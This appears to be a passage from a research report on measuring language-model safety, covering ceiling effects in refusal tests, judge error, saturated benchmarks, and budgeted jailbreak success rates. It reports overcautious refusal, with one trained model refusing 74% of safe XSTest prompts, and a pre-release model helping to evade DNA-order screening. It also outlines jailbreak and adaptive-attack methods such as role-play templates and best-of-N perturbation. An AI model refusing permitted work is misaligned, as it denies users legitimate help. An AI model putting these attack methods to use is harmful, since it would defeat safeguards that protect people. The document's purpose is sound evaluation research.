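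Changing the judge can have an even bigger effect. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) ran two judges over the same 12 million replies from one small model. One judge flagged 4.4% as harmful and the other flagged 0.3%, a gap about seven times as large as the one between the models of strength 5 and 7 on a direct test.

A judge can also miss failures, which makes a perfect score less reassuring. Suppose a judge never raises a false alarm but catches only one real failure in five. If it flags none of 100 replies, the rule of three limits the rate of *caught* failures to 3%, so the true failure rate could be as high as 15%. That calculation requires knowing what share of failures the judge misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies a judge with roughly that catch rate in a commercial system, points out that without independent human labels, a measured rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate.

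*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating a judge's error rates on replies that people have labelled, then using them to correct the score. This works well in the middle of the scale, but near the ceiling, estimating a 1% false alarm rate to within 0.3 points takes about 4,200 labelled safe replies. It is easier to have people read every reply the judge flags, which is only one or two in a hundred at these failure rates, and a random sample of the rest. This removes the false alarms, but the sampling limits remain.

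### What a ceiling does to a dose-response curve

In a dose-response study, scores level off near 100% whether or not further training still works. They would level off even if every 500 safety examples kept adding two units of strength.

| Safety examples | Strength | Refusal rate at zero pressure | At pressure 4 | At pressure 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 73.1% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| 500 | 3 | 95.3% | 26.9% | 1.8% |
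| 1,000 | 5 | 99.3% | 73.1% | 11.9% |
| 1,500 | 7 | 99.9% | 95.3% | 50.0% |
| 2,000 | 9 | 99.99% | 99.3% | 88.1% |

Judging by the direct scores alone, the first 500 examples seem to produce most of the improvement, and going beyond 1,000 seems pointless. At pressure 4, the same models seem to improve fastest between 500 and 1,000 examples and to level off after 1,500. At pressure 7, the first 500 examples seem almost useless because the attack breaks nearly every model, which is a floor effect, the opposite of a ceiling effect. Adding pressure therefore changes which differences the test hides, so a study that covers a wide range of doses needs several levels of pressure.

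Kaur similarly argues that an attack with a high success rate is a poor test of safety if it breaks safe and unsafe models alike. Suppose one attack breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones, while another breaks 90% and 85%. A single failure of the first attack is better evidence that a model is safe than five independent failures of the second.

A ceiling also shrinks the effects that researchers estimate. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, simulated people taking a test twice, with a medium-sized true improvement, and then capped the scores. In samples of 100 people, the ordinary analysis underestimated the improvement by 15% when the cap affected 10% of the first scores, and by 39% when it affected 30%. When the true scores were more spread out the second time, it underestimated the improvement by 44% and 72%.

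They compared this with a Tobit model, which treats a maximum score as "at least this much". In real data from 96 young adults who had to recall 12 words, a third got full marks in one session and 42% in the next. The ordinary analysis found an improvement of 0.18 words, which was not statistically significant, while the Tobit model found a significant improvement of 0.38 words. A ceiling can distort the slope of a curve as badly as a difference between averages. In *Mood changes of children and adolescents in dance classes*, where 28.8% of mood ratings after class were at the maximum, the estimated effect of mood before class rose from 0.28 to 0.63 once the analysis allowed for the ceiling.

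The hardest distortion to spot is in interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose researchers test whether extra safety data works better with one training method than another. The extra data raises a model's strength from 3 to 5 with method A, and from 5 to 7 with method B, which starts from a stronger model. The gain is the same, but the direct refusal rate rises by 4.1 percentage points with A and 0.6 with B, so the data appears to work seven times better with A. *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects* describes the same problem in surgery, where an artificial ceiling reduces the measured gains of patients who were already doing well.

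A ceiling can also hide a real interaction. Suppose methods A and B both start at strength 5, and the extra data raises A to 7 and B to 9. The data adds twice as much strength with B. On the direct test, the gains are 0.58 and 0.66 points, a difference too small for an ordinary study to detect. At pressure 7, the gains are 38 and 76 points.

Wang and Li found both errors in simulations where the first and second scores shared a ceiling. With 100 people, a moderate correlation between the predictors, and only 10% of first scores at the ceiling, the ordinary analysis found a nonexistent interaction 70% of the time, instead of the expected 5%. Where there was a real interaction, the analysis underestimated its size by 93%.

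Statistical corrections can't do much to separate models on a direct refusal test that nearly all of them pass. The simulated tests had at most 30% of first scores at the maximum, and the Tobit method assumes that the true scores follow a bell curve. The natural correction for refusal rates is to convert them to log-odds, the logarithm of refusals divided by failures, which at zero pressure equals strength exactly in the logistic model. *Robustness of statistical methods* (Šimkovic and Träuble, 2019) found that such transformations worked well when they matched the type of ceiling. But on 100 prompts, two failures give a strength of 3.9, one gives 4.6, and none gives infinity, so the correction can't distinguish between models that refuse all 100.

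### Equal scores, equal models and crossing curves

None of this is evidence that two models with the same score differ, because two equally strong models would also tie at the ceiling. Two models of strength 7 would both score 100 in 83% of tests, while models of strengths 5 and 9 would both do so in 50%, so a tie at 100 slightly favours the equal pair. But models of strengths 7 and 9 would tie at 100 in 90% of tests, so the same tie slightly favours that pair over the equal one. In either comparison, the tie should barely change anyone's mind about whether the models differ.

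Researchers can therefore wrongly blame the ceiling when a test shows no difference. Šimkovic and Träuble recount a dispute over a 2008 study in which Schnall reported that people judged moral lapses less harshly after seeing words about cleanliness. When another team repeated the study and found no effect, Schnall argued that too many participants had given the maximum rating for a difference to show. Others reanalysed the data, including with a Tobit model, and still found no significant effect. One simulation suggested that, even with the ceiling, the repeat study had a 70 to 84% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. A developer makes the same kind of argument by saying that extra safety training made a model tougher and blaming the test for not showing it. The developer may be right, but the evidence has to come from a test that puts the model under pressure, and in the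 experiment by Pham and colleagues, attack success levelled off along with direct harm.

Testing whether two models are equivalent does not solve the problem either. Such a test has to show that the difference between them lies within a margin chosen in advance, which takes a large sample of its own. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which compares models with their compressed versions on benchmarks, puts the typical requirement at 1,855 items for a margin of two percentage points. Models that score near 100% can also pass this test and still differ widely under pressure. The models of strength 5, 7 and 9 lie within one point of each other at zero pressure, so they would count as equivalent under that margin, although they refuse 12%, 50% and 88% of requests at pressure 7.

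Models with near-perfect scores can also differ in how they treat harmless requests. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests. In one version, the average rate of unsafe replies on three broader safety benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but refusals of safe prompts in XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. Part of that version's safety score may come from refusing anything that looks suspicious.

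The simple model also assumes that pressure weakens every safeguard at the same rate. If the rates differ, two models' refusal curves can cross. Suppose the log-odds of refusal at pressure p are 9 − 2p for model A and 6 − 0.5p for model B. At zero pressure, A refuses 99.99% of requests and B 99.75%. At pressure 2, both refuse 99.3%. At pressure 4, A refuses 73% and B 98%, and at pressure 6, A refuses 5% and B 95%. Spagliardi and colleagues' version of the model can't represent such a crossing, because it gives different slopes to prompts but not to models. On any given prompt, the model with the higher estimated strength always has the higher chance of a safe reply.

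Real models don't behave this neatly. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), attacks raised the average rate of unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three systems gave fewer unsafe replies under attack. Stewart and colleagues found that one strength per model was not enough to explain the HarmBench results of 81 models. Even after they removed the copyright items, their predictions improved when they gave each model separate strengths for direct requests and for requests that come with a passage of context. In their main analysis, which included the copyright items, those two strengths had a correlation of 0.785, so a model that does well on one usually does well on the other, but there are many exceptions. For models like A and B, even a direct test with a million prompts and a flawless judge would correctly put A first, even though A is the one that breaks at pressure 6.

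## Are the refusal tests run on current models saturated, and do harder prompts help?

The older refusal tests are largely saturated for current models, and OpenAI has said so about its own tests. Harder prompts help for a while because models fail some of them, so scores vary again. But a model that does better on harder prompts isn't necessarily harder to break, and OpenAI's published results include cases where the two didn't improve together.

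### OpenAI retires its standard test

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on how it tested the model before release, includes results from the company's standard test of requests that OpenAI's policies forbid, such as requests for hateful content or illicit advice. Recent models scored close to perfectly. OpenAI concluded that the test "no longer provides a useful signal of incremental changes" in safety and planned to stop publishing the scores. The reasoning version of GPT-5 scored slightly below its predecessor, o3, on one category of personal-data requests and above it on another, but OpenAI treated neither difference as real.

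Its replacement, called Production Benchmarks, uses multi-turn conversations in several languages that resemble real ones with ChatGPT. OpenAI built them around cases that its models were not yet handling well (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026), so the failure rates don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. A language model judges whether each reply breaks OpenAI's policies. The score is the share of replies that are not unsafe, which isn't quite a refusal rate, because a harmless and helpful answer also counts as a success.

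The new set immediately showed differences between models. GPT-5-main, the fast version of GPT-5, did significantly better than the older GPT-4o on requests for illicit help, both violent and nonviolent. It did significantly worse on threatening hate and exploitative sexual content, although OpenAI staff who read the sexual-content failures judged them low severity. Three other apparent declines were not statistically significant.

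### The harder set a year later

OpenAI still uses Production Benchmarks. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives scores for several generations of reasoning models, all tested without the additional filters used in the finished product. The table shows the share of replies that were not unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol is the largest of three GPT-5.6 models.

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
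|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 95.5% | 97.5% | 97.1% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 99.0% | 99.3% | 100% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Extremism | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 96.2% |
| Hate | 80.8% | 92.7% | 94.3% | 100% | 98.2% |
| Self-harm | 92.6% | 96.1% | 98.7% | 91.7% | 94.5% |
| Gore | 80.0% | 87.7% | 83.1% | 80.0% | 70.8% |
| Sexual content | 93.3% | 94.0% | 93.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
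| Sexual content involving minors | 91.6% | 94.8% | 96.6% | 93.8% | 97.3% |

Parts of the harder set are already saturated. GPT-5.1, the oldest model in the table, got 99% on nonviolent illicit behaviour and 100% on extremism. Judging by the fractions in the scores, the nonviolent category has about 300 conversations, so the best and worst models on it are about four conversations apart.

The other rows leave more room for improvement, but the categories are small. Every extremism score is consistent with a set of 53 conversations. If that is the size, the drop from 100% for GPT-5.4 to 92.5% for GPT-5.5 is four conversations, and by a standard exact test, two equally safe models would differ by at least that much about 12% of the time. The gore scores are consistent with a set of 65. GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed 19 of those and GPT-5.5 would have failed 13, a difference that could easily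 be chance. GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model that scored 60%, would have failed 26, which is harder to attribute to chance. Telling a true rate of 95% from one of 97% would take about 1,500 conversations per model, by the formula used earlier for comparing failure rates. A set can therefore be too small to rank models even when their scores are well below its ceiling.

Whether the set is saturated also depends on which models are tested. In August 2026, OpenAI published more widely spread scores for six models, from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.6 Luna. The scores ranged from 93.4% to 99.7% on nonviolent illicit behaviour and from 82.9% to 99.1% on sexual content involving minors. A researcher comparing weakly trained models might find the same prompts adequate.

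OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) still reports results on Production Benchmarks, but its main measure is now the "safe completion rate", which covers a model's actions as well as its replies. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on all the safety evaluations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026), for a smaller model, also has a section on challenging prompts. Attacks were more informative about the newest models, released in November. Mowshowitz's commentary on their system card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), says OpenAI found that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.

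That kind of adjustment could make refusal scores misleading. If a developer responds to a model's weaker resistance by making it refuse more kinds of requests, its refusal rate may rise even though each refusal is easier to overcome.

### HarmBench still varies, but for several reasons

Public benchmarks have the same problem. HELM Safety, a leaderboard run by Stanford researchers, averages five benchmarks into one score. Stewart and colleagues audited its June 2026 results for 81 models, looking for a dataset that measures how readily models decline harmful requests. Four of the five seemed suitable, but on three of those (SimpleSafetyTests, the harmful half of XSTest, and a set of conversations that people wrote to provoke a model), mean pass rates were between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every item.

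Those averages probably understate how close the models are to the ceiling. Two language models judged each reply on a five-point scale, and the audit counted a pass only if both gave full marks. The pool also includes weak models, which lower the average and which these datasets may still measure well. Only HarmBench, with a mean pass rate of 67%, had enough variation to study item by item.

The variation on HarmBench could still come from something other than refusal. Stewart and colleagues checked for this with two kinds of test that psychologists use to evaluate exams.

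The researchers first tested whether one number per model is enough to explain its results. If HarmBench measures a single ability, a model's overall strength and each item's difficulty should be enough to predict which items the model passes. The researchers hid a fifth of the results, fitted statistical models to the rest, and tried to predict the hidden part. Their best version with one strength per model gave the actual result an average probability of about 72% (a geometric mean). A version with three strengths, for direct requests, requests with a passage of context, and copyright requests, gave it about 77% and did better in all five random splits of the data. Seven strengths, one for each type of harm, predicted only slightly better than three.

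The improvement is moderate. It means that a single HarmBench score mixes several things, though it doesn't establish that there are exactly three abilities. A model's strength on copyright requests correlated at only 0.45 with its strength on direct requests, which makes sense if copyright results depend largely on what the model memorised.

The other test looked for items on which models from different developers get different results despite similar overall strength. If pupils at two schools have the same overall ability in maths, but nearly all the pupils at one school get a question right and nearly all those at the other get it wrong, the question must depend on something besides overall ability, perhaps a topic that only one school taught. Stewart and colleagues matched 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models of similar overall strength and found 13 such items out of 398. When they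 matched the models separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests, only one remained.

So most of the apparent differences between the two developers on particular items may come from adding unlike items together. The differences may also be partly real, because matching models on a narrower set of items can hide a real difference in that area. The developer comparison is weaker evidence than the prediction test because it uses so few models, many of them related.

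The audit matters for dose studies because a researcher who finds three benchmarks at the ceiling will naturally turn to the fourth, HarmBench. Suppose extra safety training raises a model's HarmBench score by five points. The model could have become better at declining direct requests, better at spotting harm in a long passage, or less willing to recite song lyrics. A combined leaderboard score makes the gain even harder to interpret. If two models tie on four benchmarks and differ by 20 points on HarmBench, their five-benchmark averages differ by four points, all from the benchmark whose meaning is unclear. Using only HarmBench's 200 direct requests avoids the mixture, but those requests are the part most like the saturated tests.

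### What harder prompts restore, and for how long

When harder prompts test the same ability as the easy ones, comparing models takes far fewer prompts. In the simple logistic model, telling a safeguard of strength 5 from one of strength 7 takes about 1,800 direct prompts per model. If harder prompts raised the pressure to 4, the two models would refuse 73% and 95% of them, and about 40 prompts would be enough.

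The benefit of harder prompts doesn't last, because developers keep training their models. OpenAI's tests for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that a model reads, saturate in the same way as refusal tests and show how quickly this can happen. The GPT-5.6 card of July 2026 introduced a new set of automated attacks. Eight weeks later, OpenAI reported that resistance to attacks hidden in outside content had risen from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. Resistance to attacks by users who try to override a developer's instructions had reached 99.99%, which OpenAI called saturated. OpenAI had also retired two older prompt injection tests because they were saturated.

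Much of that improvement is probably real, since the failure rate on hidden attacks fell by a factor of about 18. But OpenAI trained Astra with an automated attacker from the same programme that supplied the tests, so the scores may rise faster than resistance to other kinds of attack. For the jailbreak tests, OpenAI took the useful precaution of having half the prompts written by an attacker model that was not used to produce training data.

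Generating new prompts avoids some of this, since a model can't have memorised a conversation that doesn't exist yet. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI introduced tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in which a simulated user reacts to what the model writes. OpenAI says these tests enabled further progress in areas where older tests had saturated. However, two models no longer face the same questions. Cold replies at the start may lead to an easier or harder conversation than warm ones, so researchers need many conversations per model to average this out.

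The way researchers choose hard prompts can also bias a comparison. Suppose an older and a newer model are equally safe. Each fails 200 of the same 10,000 prompts, and 100 of these prompts are failed by both. If a developer builds a harder test from the 200 prompts the older model failed, the older model scores 0% and the newer one scores 50%. The effect is smaller in practice, because a model's replies vary between runs and developers usually draw on failures by several models, but it always favours models that weren't used to select the prompts.

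In the Astra card, OpenAI acknowledges this for the fixed jailbreak prompts. Attacker models had written them to break earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to score lower. Astra's high scores show that it resists attacks that worked before, but the gap between its scores and its predecessors' overstates how much safer Astra is.

A dose-response study can avoid the bias by using a model outside the study to choose the prompts. If the researchers instead collect the failures of the model trained on 500 safety examples and test every model on them, the 500-example model will look worse than it is and the others will look better.

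Replacing a test also makes scores hard to compare over time. By July 2026, OpenAI had merged its hate and harassment categories and renamed another, and it warned against comparing scores from different cards because policies, judges and data change. It instead reruns older models on the current test. Researchers who vary the amount of safety training can do the same if they keep every version of their model, which is much easier than keeping a test's scores comparable for two years.

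### A harder question or more pressure

A prompt can be harder because it's ambiguous, because the harmful part emerges only over a long conversation, or because it falls near the edge of what a policy forbids. None of these adds pressure in the sense used here, so harder prompts mainly test whether the model recognises harm and which requests it refuses, rather than whether it keeps refusing them under pressure.

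For example, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 60% on OpenAI's gore category and 99% on nonviolent illicit behaviour. The gore category covers gratuitously graphic content but not help with violent acts, which has its own category. The low gore score suggests that Terra is more willing to write gruesome scenes than OpenAI would like, but it is very weak evidence of how many attempts someone would need to get Terra to help with a crime.

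The GPT-5 results allow a more direct comparison, because OpenAI ran both the harder set and a test that inserted a known jailbreak into each request from its standard set. The jailbreak test comes close to putting more pressure on the same question. GPT-5-main had beaten GPT-4o significantly on illicit requests in the harder set, which OpenAI credited to a training method that helps a model deal with ambiguous intentions. That advantage disappeared in the jailbreak test, where GPT-5-main gave safe replies to 93.4% of requests about nonviolent crime and GPT-4o to 93.7%. On violence, the figures were 94.8% and 95.5%. GPT-5-main had apparently become better at judging unclear requests but not at resisting pressure.

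The comparison isn't perfect, since the two tests use different requests and the jailbreaks were already public. A later comparison points the other way. By March 2026, OpenAI had replaced those jailbreaks with attackers that adapt over several turns, and found a large improvement in resistance between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Scores on the harder prompts also rose between those two models, from an average of 91.6% across the eight categories to 95.3%. But about two thirds of that gain came from hate and gore. The two illicit categories, which seem closest to what jailbreaks are usually for, supplied less than a tenth of it, so anyone who relied on them would have missed most of the improvement. Nonviolent illicit behaviour went from 99.0% to 99.3%, a difference of roughly one conversation.

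A model's ability to recognise harmful requests is probably correlated with its ability to resist attacks. A model is unlikely to refuse a request it doesn't recognise as harmful, so better recognition should help against attacks that disguise the request. It should help less when an attacker writes the start of the model's answer or retrains its weights, because the model may then recognise the harm and still answer.

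A dose-response study is safer if it keeps the requests fixed and raises the pressure in steps. If every version of a model gets the same 100 plain requests with no pressure, a little and a lot, any drop in refusals between steps comes from the pressure. If the researchers switch to 100 difficult requests instead, a drop could come from the wording, subject, length or policy, and more safety training might affect each of these differently. Harder prompts are still worth running as a separate outcome, especially if the extra safety examples are meant to teach judgement.

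### Why keep a test that everyone passes

A saturated test can still detect a large decline, though not much improvement. The best recent example comes from the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a group that tests AI models for biological risks. One of SecureBio's benchmarks asks a model to help evade the checks that DNA manufacturers use to stop dangerous orders. Earlier OpenAI models that SecureBio tested before release had refused every request in it, even with the separate biological filters turned off. By the usual standard, the benchmark was saturated as a refusal test, and a researcher might have dropped it.

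With the filters off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of the requests, while a version with its biological safeguards deliberately removed refused none. Sometimes the model replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and kept helping. This reduces the immediate danger, but SecureBio pointed out that the same help could transfer to harmful material. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on October 30, four days after it got access. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused 100% of the requests, and released the model on November 17.

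Every version with the full set of production safeguards also refused 100% of the requests because the outer filters blocked them, so a test of the finished product would have missed the problem. Using refusals to study safety training requires turning such filters off, as OpenAI does for its Production Benchmarks.

Direct tests catch collapses but tend to miss gradual losses. In the logistic model, if a safeguard falls from strength 9 to strength 2, the model fails about 12 out of 100 direct requests, which is easy to notice. If it falls only from 9 to 7, the model will most likely still get a perfect score, although it now gives in about four times as often at pressure 7. A developer who checks each new version only with direct requests could miss a large loss of resistance that builds up over several releases.

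Most people who use a chatbot aren't attacking it, which is another reason to keep measuring how models respond without adversarial pressure. Someone in distress who asks about self-harm doesn't usually write a jailbreak first, so they depend on how the model answers an ordinary message. A model that resisted attacks well but handled ordinary messages badly would be worse for most users than the reverse.

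OpenAI now uses real traffic to estimate how often a new model will break its policies. It takes past conversations from users who allow it, has the new model rewrite the last reply, and counts violations using automated labels. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI estimated about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies. It also predicted that replies with forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% with GPT-5.5 to 0.07%, while unacceptable mental health replies would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. A list of 100 prompts would be too short to distinguish any of these rates from zero.

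This method gets around the ceiling by using more data instead of harder questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.05% to 0.07%, it would need about 185,000 conversations per model, even at OpenAI's fairly lenient significance threshold of 10%. A company with ChatGPT's traffic can collect that many, but an academic group usually can't. OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the results with that model's actual record, and the estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2. OpenAI cautions that its automated labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. It also made no correction for testing many categories at once, so one or two of the significant changes could be false alarms.

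OpenAI described an earlier version of these traffic estimates mainly as a check for worrying regressions, and direct refusal tests can serve the same purpose in a dose-response study. They can confirm that the model trained at each dose declines plain requests, and flag a training run that went wrong. A model that fails this check needs fixing before anyone measures how deep its safety training goes, because counting the attempts needed to break it is of little use if it complies on the first.

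## How should attack success be measured when the attacker adapts and has a budget?

Once every version of a model refuses plain requests, researchers can measure how much effort it takes to break each one. An attack success rate needs to be reported with a description of the attacker and a budget, meaning a limit on attempts, computing power, money or hours. Without these, a rate of 5% could describe a model that withstood weeks of expert work or one that only recognised some old jailbreaks copied from the internet.

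### Fixed lists of known jailbreaks

The simplest attacker uses a fixed list of jailbreaks that have worked before. Researchers apply them to a set of harmful requests and count the harmful answers. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, which an industry consortium released in October 2026, works this way. Researchers sent 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, to eight open-weight models. They then sent the same requests disguised with techniques from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. The results cover eleven techniques. Every attack was a single message, and none changed in response to the model's replies.

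Testing the same requests with and without a disguise is much more informative than testing either version alone. On violent crime, the models gave unsafe replies to 1.56% of plain requests and 16.67% of disguised ones. On sexual content, the rate fell slightly, from 20.31% to 17.67%. The worst category's unsafe reply rate was 13 times the best category's on plain requests, but only about 1.5 times on disguised ones.

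The result also depends on which attack techniques are on the list. Role-play and templates produced unsafe replies 35.7% of the time and structured wrappers 32.8%, while four other groups, including unusual encodings and small changes to the text, produced them 12.0% to 14.9% of the time. A list with more role-play would probably have made the same models look weaker.

MLCommons keeps its attacks secret because a developer who has the prompts can train a model on them, which raises the score without making the model harder to break in general. Secrecy helps, but the techniques are public, and some are several years old. Developers can also train a model to refuse any prompt that looks like a jailbreak, even if the request inside it is harmless. That may be why three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. The models may also have misinterpreted the disguised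 requests, or the judge may have misinterpreted the replies, and the benchmark can't yet be used to distinguish between these explanations.

Unsafe replies average 18.65% on this benchmark, which leaves plenty of room to measure improvement. But a fixed list of attacks can saturate over time, as direct refusal tests do, and in a dose-response study this can happen during the study. Safety data often includes known jailbreaks, so a model trained on more of it may score better simply because it has seen more of the test's attacks.

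### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker tailors the attack to a particular model or defence, changing it until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in outside content, attacks from a fixed list succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks 96%. For two defences that rely on carefully arranged prompts, the attack success rate rose from about 1% to more than 95%.

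The gap is so large that a low score on a fixed list of attacks is very weak evidence of a defence's strength against someone who studies it. This matters especially for safety training because three of the 12 defences relied on training the model on attacks, and all three failed. Nasr and colleagues argue that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalize to new ones.

Automated adaptive attacks are weaker than human ones. On a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 participants in a public competition collectively succeeded every time. Part of that difference may be due to budget rather than skill, since hundreds of people can make many attempts.

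Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. That is a sensible way to test a claim of security, but a dose-response study needs to measure the difficulty. If a model trained on 500 safety examples takes ten minutes to break and one trained on 5,000 takes a week, an attacker with an unlimited budget breaks both, and the comparison shows no benefit from the extra training.

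### Success at a stated budget

Suppose that an attacker makes independent attempts at a request, each with probability *p* of success. The chance that all *N* attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Each request has its own *p*, and the attack success rate at budget *N* is the average over all requests:

success at N = average of 1 − (1 − p)^N

Two models with the same refusal rate can score very differently on this measure. Suppose both refuse 99.9% of single attempts. For model A, every request has the same probability of success per attempt, p = 0.001. For model B, 1% of requests have p = 0.1 and the rest can't be broken.

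| Attempts per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 1.0% |

With one attempt per request, the two models fail at the same average rate, but with 1,000 attempts, model A fails on 63% of requests and model B on 1%. A single-attempt test can't distinguish them, however many requests it contains, because it measures only the average of *p*, and the models differ in how *p* varies between requests.

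Model B isn't necessarily safer than Model A. An attacker needs only about ten attempts on average to get B to comply with a request it defends weakly. If those requests are the most dangerous ones, a casual attacker could do more harm with B than with A. A success rate at a given budget counts all requests equally, so researchers should also check which requests succeed.

For a given average *p*, attack success at any larger budget is highest when every request is equally vulnerable, as in model A. A single-attempt failure rate therefore sets an upper limit on success at *N* independent attempts, but the limit is often too loose to be useful. For example, a failure rate of 0.1% allows any attack success rate up to 63% at 1,000 attempts.

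Measuring attack success also requires defining an attempt. An attacker can reword the request or resend it unchanged, which may get a different reply because models choose their words partly at random. Suppose 10% of wordings succeed half the time and the others never do. Trying ten wordings once each works about 40% of the time, while trying one wording ten times works only 10% of the time. For this reason, *Escaping Alignment* sets separate budgets for the number of wordings and the number of replies per wording. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks.

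### Why the last requests take so long to break

The chance that a model withstands every attempt at a single request falls exponentially as attempts accumulate, but the average of that chance over a set of requests usually falls far more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why, using results from best-of-N, an attack that keeps making small random changes to a request until one version gets through. The data covered 159 HarmBench requests and several leading models of the time.

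For most of the models, the average followed a power law. When success is already high, this means that

share of requests still unbroken ≈ a × N^(−b)

where *a* and *b* are constants for a given model and attack. If b = 0.4, for example, every tenfold increase in attempts divides the unbroken share by about 2.5. If half the requests survive 100 attempts, about 20% survive 1,000 and 8% survive 10,000.

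The slow decline comes from mixing easy and hard requests. After *N* attempts, most requests with *p* well above 1/N have been broken, and those still unbroken mostly have *p* below 1/N, so the unbroken share depends on how many requests have very small *p*. For example, if the values of *p* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − p)^N is exactly 1/(N + 1), which for large *N* is a power law with b = 1. If more requests have *p* near zero, *b* is smaller and the decline is slower. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law appears only if the distribution of *p* near zero also follows a power law.

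This explanation also accounts for an exception, Llama 3 8B, against which attack success rose faster than any power law. Every request succeeded at least once within the permitted number of attempts, so no group of extremely hard requests slowed the rise in average success.

*Escaping Alignment* disputes the power law. In its model, the logarithm of *p* roughly follows a bell curve across requests, which leaves fewer extremely hard requests than a power law requires. The exponent *b* then rises slowly as attempts increase. The two models are similar over a short range, but a power law fitted to a few hundred attempts would overestimate how many requests still fail after 10,000. The evidence for the rising exponent comes from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly from attacks that add random noise to the model's internal representation of the text. The result may therefore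 not hold for the larger models in the earlier data.

Neither curve is reliable when some requests are unbreakable, as in model B. A request that survives 1,000 attempts could have a *p* of zero or, by the rule of three, as high as about 0.3%. The data looks the same in both cases, but a power law assumes that every request will eventually be broken.

### Forecasting large budgets from small samples

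Making 10,000 attempts at every request, for every dose of safety training, takes a lot of compute. Researchers can instead make fewer attempts, estimate how *p* varies across requests, and calculate the attack success rate at a larger budget.

Schaeffer and colleagues found a better way to predict attack success at large budgets than extending the success curve from small ones. Their method fits a distribution to the estimated values of *p* and deals separately with requests for which every attempt failed. If all 100 attempts at a request fail, its *p* is probably below a few percent, and the method uses the number of such requests to estimate how much of the distribution lies near zero. On simulated data, this reduced the error in the exponent about tenfold. Extending the curve would have taken 100 to 10,000 times as much computing to reach the same accuracy.

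Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, applied a similar approach to several real attacks. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted success at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They found that the best attack with one attempt may not be the best with more attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to the text did worse than a more sophisticated one at first but overtook it by the fifteenth attempt.

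In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast the worst case instead of the average. They predicted how likely the most effective query would be to work if people sent a model 90,000 different queries seeking the same dangerous information. To do this, they estimated each query's chance of success in a much smaller sample, plotted the ten highest values on a scale where extremes should lie along a straight line, and extended the line. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

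Accuracy to within a factor of ten is useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model, but it is too coarse to compare similar amounts of safety training unless the extra training has a very large effect. Most of the experiments also tracked the probability of one specific harmful output, which takes less compute than sampling whole answers but misses harmful answers worded differently.

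All these methods assume that future attempts resemble past ones. Jones and colleagues point out that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model. A forecast based on random variations is best read as the success rate of an attacker who keeps trying but doesn't adapt, and a skilled attacker may need far fewer attempts.

### Attempts, compute and hours

The success rate within a fixed number of attempts doesn't show how much effort an attack took. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models, one that complies on the first attempt and one that complies on the tenth. With a budget of ten attempts, both have a success rate of 100%, although the second took ten times the effort. Attempts also differ in how much computation they need. One step of an attack that searches through the model's weights may require more than a hundred runs of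 the model, while one step of a template attack requires a single run.

They therefore measured effort in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, and plotted attack success against the total number used. They summarised each curve by the amount of computing at which success first reached 50%. This measure puts very different attacks on one scale and converts fairly easily into money.

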